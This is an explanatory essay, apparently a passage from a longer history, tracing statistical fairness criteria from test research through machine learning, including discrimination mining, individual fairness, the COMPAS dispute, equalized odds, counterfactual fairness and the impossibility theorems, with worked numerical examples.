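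Anderson treats equality as a relation between people rather than a share of something, although some of the means to it are shares. In the reply to critics, Anderson uses the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools even where Black and white children had equal resources. The Court cited evidence that segregation harmed Black children's learning. Anderson argues that segregation would have been wrong even if Black children had borne it without harm, because it branded them as inferior. Anderson allows, however, that if a flu gave Black children only a cold but threatened to kill white children, a state could separate the pupils until the epidemic passed. The two policies could produce the same enrolment figures and differ only in the state's reason for them.

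## 2008 to 2017: computer scientists define fairness again and prove that definitions conflict

### Searching records for discrimination

Computer scientists came to the problem through data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases. Banks used such patterns to decide who should get credit, and a program that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that a bank cannot prevent this just by deleting race or sex from its records, because other information may reveal them.

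Their method searches the records for rules of the form "people with features A and B get outcome C". A is a protected feature such as race, B is the context, such as living in a certain city, and C is usually something bad. A measure called extended lift gives the effect of adding A to the rule:

extended lift = P(C | A, B) / P(C | B).

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the study by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an invented example of a lender that puts 25 per cent of all New Yorkers in its bad credit class, but 75 per cent of Black New Yorkers. The lift is 75 divided by 25, or 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, α, and treats every rule with a lift of α or more as discriminatory.

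The method can also detect redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, when the records do not include race. Suppose the lender puts 95 per cent of applicants from one neighbourhood in the bad class, and 80 per cent of the people there are Black according to the census. If the applicants have the same racial mix as the residents, 80 of every 100 are Black, and only five of the 100 are not in the bad class. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black applicants, or about 94 per cent, are in the bad class. The lift is therefore at least 3.7.

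Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. One rule, with a lift of 9, concerned the 18 customers who had large savings and had held their jobs for one to four years. Two of them had a bad rating, and both were over 52. A pattern that depends on two people is weak evidence. One search, which ignored patterns found in fewer than three people in a thousand, produced 20 million rules that mentioned a protected feature. A search that large will produce some high lifts by chance, so a high lift is better treated as a reason to investigate.

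The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In another context, 96.3 per cent of customers had a good rating, but only 11 of the 13 women who were not single did. These women's disadvantage looks small when measured by the lift for good ratings (0.88) but large when measured by the lift for bad ratings (4.15).

### What the first computing surveys counted

*A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) collected methods from law, economics, statistics and data mining. Its basic measures all compare the share of one group that is denied a benefit with the share of another. The table applies four of them to the college from the opening example, which rejected 68 per cent of group 2 and 50 per cent of group 1.

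| Measure | Calculation | Value | Use, according to Romei and Ruggieri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.68 − 0.50 | 0.18 | mentioned in UK legislation |
| Risk ratio | 0.68 / 0.50 | 1.36 | favoured by the EU Court of Justice |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.32 / 0.50 | 0.64 | main measure in US law |
| Odds ratio | 1.36 / 0.64 | 2.1 | common in legal research |

Thresholds also vary. The college fails the American four-fifths rule for hiring, because its ratio of 0.64 is below 0.8. Another American rule came from a 1977 case on jury selection. Under that rule, a group is under-represented if the number selected is more than three standard deviations below the number expected by chance. Group 2 makes up half the applicants, so its expected number is 41 of the 82 places, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. It received 32, which is two standard deviations below 41, so the college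 passes this rule.

Two years later, Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, sorted the measures into four types. Statistical tests check whether chance could explain a gap between groups, and absolute measures give the size of the gap. Conditional measures give the part of the gap that legitimate differences don't explain. Structural measures count the individuals who seem to have suffered discrimination.

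Conditional measures can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to two university programmes, one of which admits half its applicants and the other a tenth, regardless of sex. If 80 of the men but only 20 of the women apply to the easier programme, the university admits 42 men and 18 women. The choice of programme explains the whole 24-point gap, so the conditional measure is zero. Romei and Ruggieri cite a 1975 study of a real university where an apparent disadvantage for women disappeared when researchers compared applicants within departments. Zero is the right answer only if the choice of programme is a legitimate explanation, which it might not be if teachers had steered women away from the easier programme. Žliobaitė accepted that analysts have to argue for their choice of explanations.

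Among the absolute measures, Žliobaitė recommended the normalised difference, which divides the gap in selection rates by the largest gap possible with the same number of places. If the college gave all 82 places to group 1, the gap would be 0.82, so the normalised difference is 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22. Žliobaitė tested the measures on artificial data with known amounts of discrimination, and found the plain difference unreliable when the groups or the decisions were very unbalanced. For example, if nine in ten people belong to the protected group and nine in ten get a loan, the plain difference cannot exceed 0.11, even if the bank rejects only people from that group. Žliobaitė advised against ratios, including the one American courts use, because they can make discrimination look severe where there is almost none.

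Nearly all the measures in both surveys are versions of independence, either for everyone at once or among people who share some legitimate characteristic. They compare decisions across groups but don't measure whether the decisions turned out to be right. This suited the data, since a bank's records show whom it refused but not whether those people would have repaid. One exception, balanced residuals, requires the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes to be the same in both groups. It resembles a weaker form of Cleary's definition of test bias. Under either definition, a model that perfectly reproduces the recorded outcomes will pass even if those outcomes are discriminatory.

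### Similar people, similar chances

Žliobaitė also required a fair model to give the same prediction to two people who differ only in a protected characteristic. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already proposed a broader condition that covers people who are merely similar. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, let D be the distance between two sets of probabilities, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, which measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. The condition is

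D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are at distance 0.05, their chances of admission may differ by at most five percentage points.

A fixed cutoff usually violates this condition, because an applicant just above it is certain to get in and one just below it is certain not to. If one mark on the test corresponds to a distance of 0.05, the chance of admission must rise from 0 to 1 over at least 20 marks, so the college has to hold a lottery for applicants in the middle. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition but ignores what the college wants. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the institution choose the rule that best serves its aims among those that satisfy the condition.

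They did not think independence was enough, because an advertiser could serve people with HIV at the same rate as everyone else and still turn away all those who have AIDS. They also showed that their own condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the groups are already close. Suppose each member of group 1 is paired with a member of group 2 so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If that average is 0.18, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 0.18.

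The definition depends on where the distances come from. Ideally, according to Dwork and colleagues, they would express the truth about who is similar for the task at hand. Otherwise, they should be society's best approximation, open to public discussion and perhaps set by a regulator. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They pointed out that lenders and colleges already use rough versions of it, such as credit scores. They also considered asking experts to judge pairs of people, but even 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs, so they wanted to know how few judgements they needed. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also raises the question of what "similar" means, and mentions a later proposal by Christina Ilvento to rely on a human arbiter.

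A bad choice of distance can hide the discrimination the condition is meant to prevent. Žliobaitė describes a segregated city where a bank knows only where applicants live. If it rejects everyone from the Black neighbourhood and accepts everyone from the white one, each person gets the same decision as the people most similar to them.

People can also disagree about distance for moral reasons. Dwork and colleagues describe a view behind affirmative action that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are similar to the strongest members of the other group, whatever their scores. A distance based on this view would compare people by their rank within their own group, as the US Employment Service did in the 1980s. A distance based on raw scores would rule that practice out. The formula allows either distance, so two people can accept it and still disagree about which applicants should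 be treated alike.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a news story brought the choice of fairness criterion to public attention. COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains the method. The positive outcome here is rearrest, so a false positive is a defendant whom the tool marks as a risk but who is not rearrested.

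| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: higher risk, out of those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low risk, out of those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: rearrested, out of those marked higher risk | 63% | 59% |

(An early version of the article called the last two figures the rates at which the tool made mistakes. They are in fact the rates at which its higher-risk labels proved right, which agrees with the overall figure of 61 per cent in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the main news story.)

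ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this, citing predictive parity, which means that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group. Flores and colleagues also defended the tool, arguing that its scores were calibrated. ProPublica had found that the tool violated separation, and the tool's defenders replied that it came close to sufficiency. A Black defendant who was never rearrested could fairly object to having faced almost twice the risk of a wrong label, though a judge reading the label could answer that it meant much the same for everyone.

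*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had kept some people who were rearrested but whom it had followed for less than two years, while leaving out similar people who were not rearrested. Correcting this lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction hardly changes the false positive rates that ProPublica emphasized, because these are calculated only from people who were not rearrested. It has more effect on the predictive values that Northpointe preferred, which are calculated from both people who were rearrested and people who were not. Neither side could observe who had committed a crime, only whom the police had arrested, so if the police watch one group more closely, both sets of rates are affected.

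### Equal error rates as a definition

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave separation the name equalized odds. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it requires

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation makes the true positive rates equal when y = 1 and the false positive rates equal when y = 0. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Cole had proposed this rule for colleges in 1973, under almost the same name.

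Their objection to independence was partly about accuracy. A college that could foresee the future and admitted exactly the applicants who would succeed would admit 50 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2, and so violate independence. Equalized odds always allows perfect decisions. (It takes the recorded outcomes at face value, though, and so does this objection.)

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to adjust an existing system without retraining it. Suppose a college's test is less accurate for group 2. In group 1, it selects 80 per cent of the applicants who would succeed and 20 per cent of those who would fail. In group 2, the figures are 70 and 40 per cent. Changing decisions at random cannot make the test more accurate for group 2, but it can make it less accurate for group 1. At random, the college rejects 20 per cent of the group 1 applicants the test selected and admits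 30 per cent of those the test rejected. The true positive rate for group 1 is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the false positive rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, as in group 2. Unless the college would do better by admitting everyone or no one, this is the best adjustment it can make with only the test's yes-or-no results.

This is levelling down of the kind Parfit discussed, because nobody in group 2 is better off. Hardt and colleagues answered such worries by arguing that the adjustment makes poor predictions hurt the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about group 2. That incentive is sensible, but the adjustment also hurts the able applicants from group 1 whom the college rejects by lot. Equal opportunity is less demanding, and a college that has scores rather than yes-or-no results can meet it by setting a different cutoff for each group, without a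 lottery.

Either adjustment uses an applicant's group when deciding. Žliobaitė had argued that a model may use protected characteristics during training but not when making decisions about people, because it could then treat two otherwise identical people differently. Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualists had objected to separate prediction lines for the same reason.

Hardt and colleagues called their conditions "oblivious" because checking them requires only the group, the target and the score or decision. They proved that two situations can produce identical statistics even though group affects the outcome in different ways, so no oblivious condition can distinguish them. People might still think one fair and the other unfair.

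### What if the applicant had belonged to the other group?

To distinguish such cases, a definition has to say something about causes. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva did this in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). As *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the idea is to treat each person as similar to the person they would have been if their protected attribute had been different. A decision is counterfactually fair if

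P(D(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

X stands for the person's observed features, and D(A←b) is the decision they would have received if their group had been b. Both sides describe the same person, who actually belongs to group a.

Suppose everyone in group 1 goes to a well-funded school because of their group, and that this adds 10 points to their test score. The causal model is R = U + 10 for group 1 and R = U for group 2, where U stands for everything else that affects the score. An applicant from group 2 scores 60. The calculation has three steps:

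1. Use the observed score to infer the background factors: U = 60.
2. Change the applicant's group to group 1 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group: the score becomes 70.

If the cutoff is 65, the college rejects the applicant but would have admitted the same person in group 1, so the decision is not counterfactually fair. If the college instead takes 10 points off every score from group 1, it selects by U, and the applicant's group does not affect the decision.

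A simpler test changes only the group label and keeps everything else the same. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the counterfactual person this way, and an American court took much the same approach in a 1996 employment case that Romei and Ruggieri quote. The college with the single cutoff passes the simpler test, because it rejects an applicant with a score of 60 whichever group they list. The two versions differ on whether an applicant should bear the effects that belonging to their group had on them before they applied.

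Kusner and colleagues' version needs strong assumptions. Its users must specify which features group affects, the equations for those effects, and the distribution of the unobserved factors. Data alone usually cannot confirm these choices. For example, in another model, a person's region of birth might influence both their group and their school. Changing the group alone would then leave the school and the score unchanged, and the college could fairly use the raw score. The same records of groups and scores can fit both models. Counterfactual fairness includes in its definition the theory of causes that Hunter and Schmidt had called for in 1976.

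### Why the rates could not all be equal

Alexandra Chouldechova explained the COMPAS dispute with a short piece of algebra. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) begins with psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Researchers had just applied that field's accepted standards for predictive bias to COMPAS. A tool could meet those standards and still have very different error rates for different groups.

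Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × n. If FNR is the false negative rate, the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × p × n. Among the people selected, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

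and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The first two rows of the table show the college's actual figures. In the third row, group 2's positive predictive value rises to 0.8, which equals group 1's.

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Group 2, with PPV of 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

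In the third row, the college still admits 16 of the 20 group 2 applicants who would succeed, but only 4 of the 80 who would fail. Admitted students have the same chance of success in either group, but an applicant who would fail is four times as likely to be admitted if they are in group 1. Keeping the false positive rate at 0.2 as well would require 1 − FNR to be 3.2, which means admitting 64 applicants who would succeed from a group that has only 20.

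Applied to ProPublica's figures, the formula gives base rates of about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If Northpointe had built a tool with a positive predictive value of 61 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 44 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore remain in any tool of similar accuracy whose labels meant the same for both groups. The gap alone is not evidence of careless design, though it could still be harmful.

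Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, summarise their three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share r of the people with score r have the positive outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the positive outcome get the same average score in both groups.
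- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem says that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate. Let s be the average score of people with the positive outcome, and t the average score of everyone else. Then p = p × s + (1 − p) × t, which rearranges to

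t = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − s).

If both groups have the same s and t but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the college's score were calibrated and the applicants who would succeed averaged 0.7 in both groups, those who would fail would average 0.3 in group 1 and 0.075 in group 2.

The two exceptions are almost the same as those Darlington found for correlations in 1971. Chouldechova's formula allows one more case because it does not include the negative predictive value. A test that admits no one who would fail, but rejects a fifth of those who would succeed in each group, is imperfect but has the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups. At the college, though, 83 per cent of rejected applicants in group 1 would fail, compared with 95 per cent in group 2, so the test would still violate sufficiency.

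### How much the conflict matters in practice

These proofs concern exact equality between groups, which is not expected of real data. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested real datasets and allowed small differences between groups. They found many models that approximately met the supposedly incompatible conditions, as Dai and Xiao report, and concluded that the conflict is often smaller in practice than the theorems suggest.

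Chouldechova's formula shows when this is likely. If the college had a better test, with a positive predictive value of 0.95 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 4 and 1 per cent. A regulator that allowed differences of five points would accept that test. With the less accurate test in the table's third row, the difference would be 15 points. A smaller gap between the groups' base rates also reduces the difference in false positive rates.

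But the reply depends on measuring gaps as differences. When the positive predictive values and false negative rates are equal, the ratio of the two false positive rates equals the ratio of the groups' values of p / (1 − p). At the college, that ratio is 4 however accurate the test becomes, as long as it makes any false positives. A regulator that used ratios, as the four-fifths rule does, would see no improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' finding, because "nearly" can be quite loose when the permitted differences are a few percentage points.

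Dai and Xiao go further and argue that developers should keep conflicting measures rather than search for a consistent set, because people value different things and dropping a measure excludes somebody's view of fairness. They want researchers to define how much inconsistency is acceptable. Reporting several measures is easy, but a college setting a cutoff must still decide which gap to tolerate. Researchers also disagree about whether all of these measures describe fairness.

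The conflicts are not equally severe. For yes-or-no decisions and groups with different base rates, the three basic criteria can hold together exactly only under these conditions:

| Pair of criteria | When both can hold |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | the decisions predict the outcome perfectly |
| Independence and separation | the decisions say nothing about the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | never |

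The last row follows because a group's base rate depends only on its selection rate and its two predictive values. If all three are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak analysed the second pair in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates). For the college this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is the gap between its selection rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would make selection unrelated to the outcome. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects 30 per cent of mortgage applicants in each of two age groups. It selects 30 per cent of those who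 would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, so it satisfies both criteria, but the preselection does not help it identify who would repay.

Independence can also reduce accuracy when predictions are good. Dai and Xiao cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon that, under independence, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Even if the college knew exactly which of its 200 applicants would succeed, it would have to make at least 30 wrong decisions to equalise its selection rates. By contrast, Dai and Xiao report studies in which equalising error rates barely lowered accuracy, though the lottery above shows that it can lower accuracy substantially when a test works much worse for one group.

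Many legal and professional frameworks use independence because it does not require knowing true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing groups' base rates before relying on it, because when these differ greatly, equal selection rates force unequal error rates. But calculating base rates requires those same outcomes, so an institution that chose independence because it distrusts its records of who succeeded or repaid would have to use those records for the check.

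## 2018 to 2019: a history shows that many of the criteria were not new

Computer scientists rediscovered other ideas from test research besides Cole's rule and Darlington's exceptions. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell, researchers at Google, collected such cases in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, which they presented at a computing conference in January 2019. They compared research on educational and employment tests, mainly from 1966 to 1976, with work on machine learning since 2011.

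To make the comparison, Hutchinson and Mitchell treated a test as a simple model. Each question corresponds to a feature, or input to the model, and a person's answer is its value. A test that gives two marks for the first question and one for the second computes R = 2X₁ + X₂, much as a lender's model might add up income and savings.

### Four categories

They listed sixteen old definitions and sorted them by their form:

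- Individual criteria mention only individuals. Guion's is the one example.
- Non-comparative criteria say whether a test is fair to one group without mentioning any other. Cleary's is one of these.
- Subgroup parity criteria require some quantity to be equal across groups, as those of Thorndike, Cole, Linn, and Einhorn and Bass do.
- Correlation criteria, which are all Darlington's, use the correlation between group and score.

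The second label fits Cleary's definition only loosely. The errors around a regression line fitted to everyone average zero, so if its predictions are too low on average for one of two groups, they must be too high on average for the other.

### Old criteria and their modern names

Hutchinson and Mitchell looked for modern counterparts to fifteen of the sixteen, leaving out Darlington's "cultural optimality" because it depends on what an institution values.

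| Old criterion | Modern criterion | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Guion | individual fairness | special case, if each person's probability of success is meaningful |
| Cleary | sufficiency | same if it holds for every group and the variables are jointly normal |
| Darlington's first condition | sufficiency | same if the variables are jointly normal |
| Einhorn and Bass | sufficiency | applies only at the cutoff |
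| Linn | predictive parity, a part of sufficiency | identical |
| Petersen and Novick: Linn's condition and its converse | sufficiency | identical |
| Darlington's third condition | separation | same if the variables are jointly normal |
| Cole | equal opportunity, a part of separation | identical |
| Petersen and Novick: Cole's condition and its converse | separation | identical |
| Darlington's fourth condition | independence | same if the variables are jointly normal |
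| Thorndike; Darlington's second condition; three criteria by Marshall Jones | none | |

Only four of the fifteen are identical to a modern criterion without further assumptions. Darlington's conditions need assumptions because a correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 50, while half of group 2 score 20 and the other half 80. Both groups average 50, so group and score are uncorrelated and Darlington's fourth condition holds. But a cutoff of 60 admits half of group 2 and nobody from group 1.

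Membership in one of two groups takes only two values, so it cannot be normally distributed. The matches still hold if scores and outcomes are jointly normal within each group, with the same spreads and correlation in both groups, as in Cole's Case B.

Cleary's definition can also hold when sufficiency fails, because two groups can share a regression line while outcomes scatter more widely around it in one group. Einhorn and Bass had designed their rule to account for this difference in scatter.

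The paper contradicts its own table in two places, and the table is right both times. One passage matches Petersen and Novick's first pair with "sufficiency", although the formula printed beside it, A ⊥ D | Y, is separation. Another passage equates Darlington's second condition with independence, although the table lists no counterpart for that condition. If the groups differ in performance, the condition requires their scores to differ too, which independence forbids.

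Hutchinson and Mitchell also found a mistake in Petersen and Novick's argument against separation. Petersen and Novick were the first researchers to write down this criterion, now called equalized odds, but they rejected it partly because they thought equal true positive and true negative rates would require equal base rates. The college in the opening example is a counterexample, since both rates are 0.8 for each group although the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

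### Criteria without a counterpart

Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common name in machine learning for Thorndike's ratio of people selected to people who would succeed, but they noted some related techniques.

The ratio did appear later in commercial software. AWS's *Difference in Conditional Acceptance (DCAcc)*, a page from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a measure that divides observed positive outcomes by predicted ones in each group and subtracts one result from the other. Each quotient is the inverse of Thorndike's ratio, though the page does not mention Thorndike. For the college, the measure is 50/50 − 20/32, or about 0.38. A positive value suggests bias against the first group, which agrees with Thorndike's conclusion that the college is too generous to group 2.

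In the page's example, however, the observed outcomes are past loan approvals rather than repayments. The standard of fairness is therefore earlier lenders' decisions, whereas Thorndike wanted to compare selection with later performance. AWS closed Clarify, the tool that contains its bias measures, to new customers in June 2026.

*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), an article in a psychometrics journal, pairs Thorndike's rule with "calibration", which it defines as a selection rate equal to the base rate in each group. This definition is unusual, since calibration normally concerns people with the same score. It is also stricter than Thorndike's rule, which a college could satisfy by admitting half as many people from each group as would succeed.

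Jones's 1973 criteria compare two rankings of the same people, one by test score and one by actual performance. A test is fair to a group "at position n" if the group has the same share of the top n places in both rankings. Suppose five people from groups A and B rank A, B, A, B, A by performance, but A, A, B, B, A by test score. With three places, each ranking gives two to group A and one to group B, so the test is fair. With two places, the test is unfair to group B, which gets one place by performance but none by test score. Jones's general standard requires the shares to match for every number of places, so this test fails.

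Jones's weakest criterion, mean fairness, requires a group's average predicted score to equal its average performance. A similar but more recent criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. At the college, average scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would satisfy both criteria, while 0.6 and 0.3 would satisfy only base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases.

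### Swapping score and outcome

Swapping the score and actual performance turns separation into sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell made the same swap in other criteria and found conditions that researchers had hardly examined. The converse of calibration, for example, requires that people whose actual performance is y have an average score of y.

An imperfect score cannot meet both calibration and its converse, even in a single group. Calibration implies that the average of R × Y equals the average of R². The converse implies that this same average equals the average of Y². If both hold, the average of (R − Y)² is zero, so the score always equals the outcome.

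Psychologists have since used something like the converse condition. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* counts a model as biased if, for example, it gives different scores to groups with the same true level of a personality trait. Economists made a similar reversal much earlier, according to *Fairness Issues and Evaluation*. They first tested for pay discrimination by comparing the earnings of equally qualified men and women, and by 1984 they were also comparing the qualifications of men and women with equal earnings.

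### From test questions to algorithms

Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine learning equivalent to differential item functioning, which compares how equally able people from different groups perform on each test question. They suggested comparing the values of each feature across groups among people with the same model score. For instance, a lender could check whether applicants with the same predicted chance of repayment have different incomes depending on their group.

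Such a difference would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model adds income and savings, and that among people who score 100, group 1 averages 60 for income and 40 for savings, while group 2 averages 40 and 60. The check flags both features, even though the differences cancel out. The lender could use the check to decide which features to examine, but not to determine whether the model is unfair.

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, knew of no earlier research that had carried the method over to algorithms. They applied it to the decision instead of the inputs. An analyst first chooses a "fair attribute" W, made up of the things that may legitimately affect the decision. The algorithm shows differential functioning if people with the same W but from different groups have different chances of being selected:

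P(D = 1 | W, A = a) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, A = b).

This is the opposite of conditional statistical parity, an existing criterion close to Žliobaitė's conditional measures. Suk and Han added a distinction between a uniform pattern, in which the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of W, and a nonuniform pattern, in which it varies and may favour different groups at different levels.

Their example is an algorithm that helps teachers decide which kindergarten pupils should repeat the year. Suppose there are 100 weak and 100 strong readers in each of two groups, and the algorithm makes these recommendations:

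| | Group 1 repeats the year | Group 2 repeats the year |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Strong readers | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All pupils | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

The overall rates are equal, so the algorithm satisfies independence. The Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard method for test questions, also detects no difference. It compares the 80 recommendations for group 1 with the number expected if group made no difference, which is also 80 (60 + 20). But a weak reader in group 2 is much more likely to repeat the year than one in group 1. Suk and Han's alternative, a logistic regression, can detect this difference because it lets the effect of group vary with W.

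Suk works at a college of education and Han at the organisation that runs a business school admissions test, so the people who applied this idea to algorithms already used it on tests.

### Causes, uses and groups

Test researchers in the 1960s mostly tried to define and find unfairness, while those in the 1970s tried to define fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell thought the earlier approach more useful, because people seek justice when they believe something has been unfair, and because knowing the cause of a disparity suggests a remedy. If group 2's base rate at the college is low because lecturers mark its members harshly, the college can change the marking. Knowing that separation is met and sufficiency is violated would not suggest that remedy.

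Finding causes is difficult even for a single test question. A question about basketball might be easier for boys than for equally able girls, but *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) points out that flagging the question shows only an association with gender. The cause could be how much pupils follow the sport, in which case the question would also disadvantage boys who don't follow basketball.

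Computer scientists had also rarely asked whether fairness belongs to a model or to its use, a question on which Cleary and Thorndike had disagreed. Some trained a model to be fair at a default cutoff of 0.5, although its users may choose a different one. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson and other colleagues returned to the gap between testing a model and testing an application. They identified six assumptions that would all have to hold before developers could safely ignore that gap.

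Hutchinson and Mitchell last recommended examining how researchers define groups, including whether groups should be separate categories at all and how several characteristics combine. Other computer scientists had already begun studying combinations of characteristics by 2018. Suk and Han extended their method to such combinations in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024). Test researchers also have a technique to search for subpopulations in which a question's difficulty changes. *FairTree* (2026) adapts it so that an auditor can look for affected subgroups in a model's results.

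### A scale of compromises

Hutchinson and Mitchell turned Darlington's first three conditions, which run from a relative of sufficiency to a relative of separation, into a continuous scale with one adjustable number, λ:

ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y)^λ.

Suppose the correlation between group and performance is 0.3, and the correlation between score and performance is 0.6.

| λ | Required correlation between group and score | Equivalent condition |
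|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50 | Darlington's first (Cleary) |
| −0.5 | 0.39 | |
| 0 | 0.30 | Darlington's second (Thorndike) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | |
| 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Darlington's third |

As λ rises above 1, the required correlation moves towards zero, which is Darlington's fourth condition. Cleary's definition and equal average scores are therefore at opposite ends of the same scale, and the condition related to separation is between them.

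The formula provides no basis for preferring one value of λ, so a college whose test has a correlation of 0.25 with group could claim that λ should be 0.36 and call the test fair. Thorndike's pass mark and Petersen and Novick's utilities could already be chosen to justify a test in the same way.

For yes-or-no decisions, Hutchinson and Mitchell proposed two adjustable numbers, and required both of these ratios to be equal across groups:

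(TP + λ₁FP) / (TP + λ₂FN) and (TN + λ₁FN) / (TN + λ₂FP).

With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the ratios are the true positive and true negative rates, so the condition is separation. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, they are the reciprocals of the predictive values, so the condition is sufficiency. With both at 0.5, the first ratio at the college is 1 for group 1 and 1.33 for group 2.

This family is useless when both numbers are close to 0. If both are 0, each ratio is 1 for any decisions. If both are 0.1, the first ratio is 1 for group 1 and 1.07 for group 2. A regulator might accept that as close enough, although the college has not changed any decisions. Hutchinson and Mitchell did not advocate any particular compromise, and they repeated Darlington's warning about compromises.

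Later work on compromise has a different starting point. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, began with the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems. They measured violations by mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(R;A) measures the violation of independence, I(R;A | Y) that of separation, and I(Y;A | R) that of sufficiency. Their formulas for the last two share all but one term, so subtracting one from the other gives

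I(Y;A | R) − I(R;A | Y) = I(A;Y) − I(A;R).

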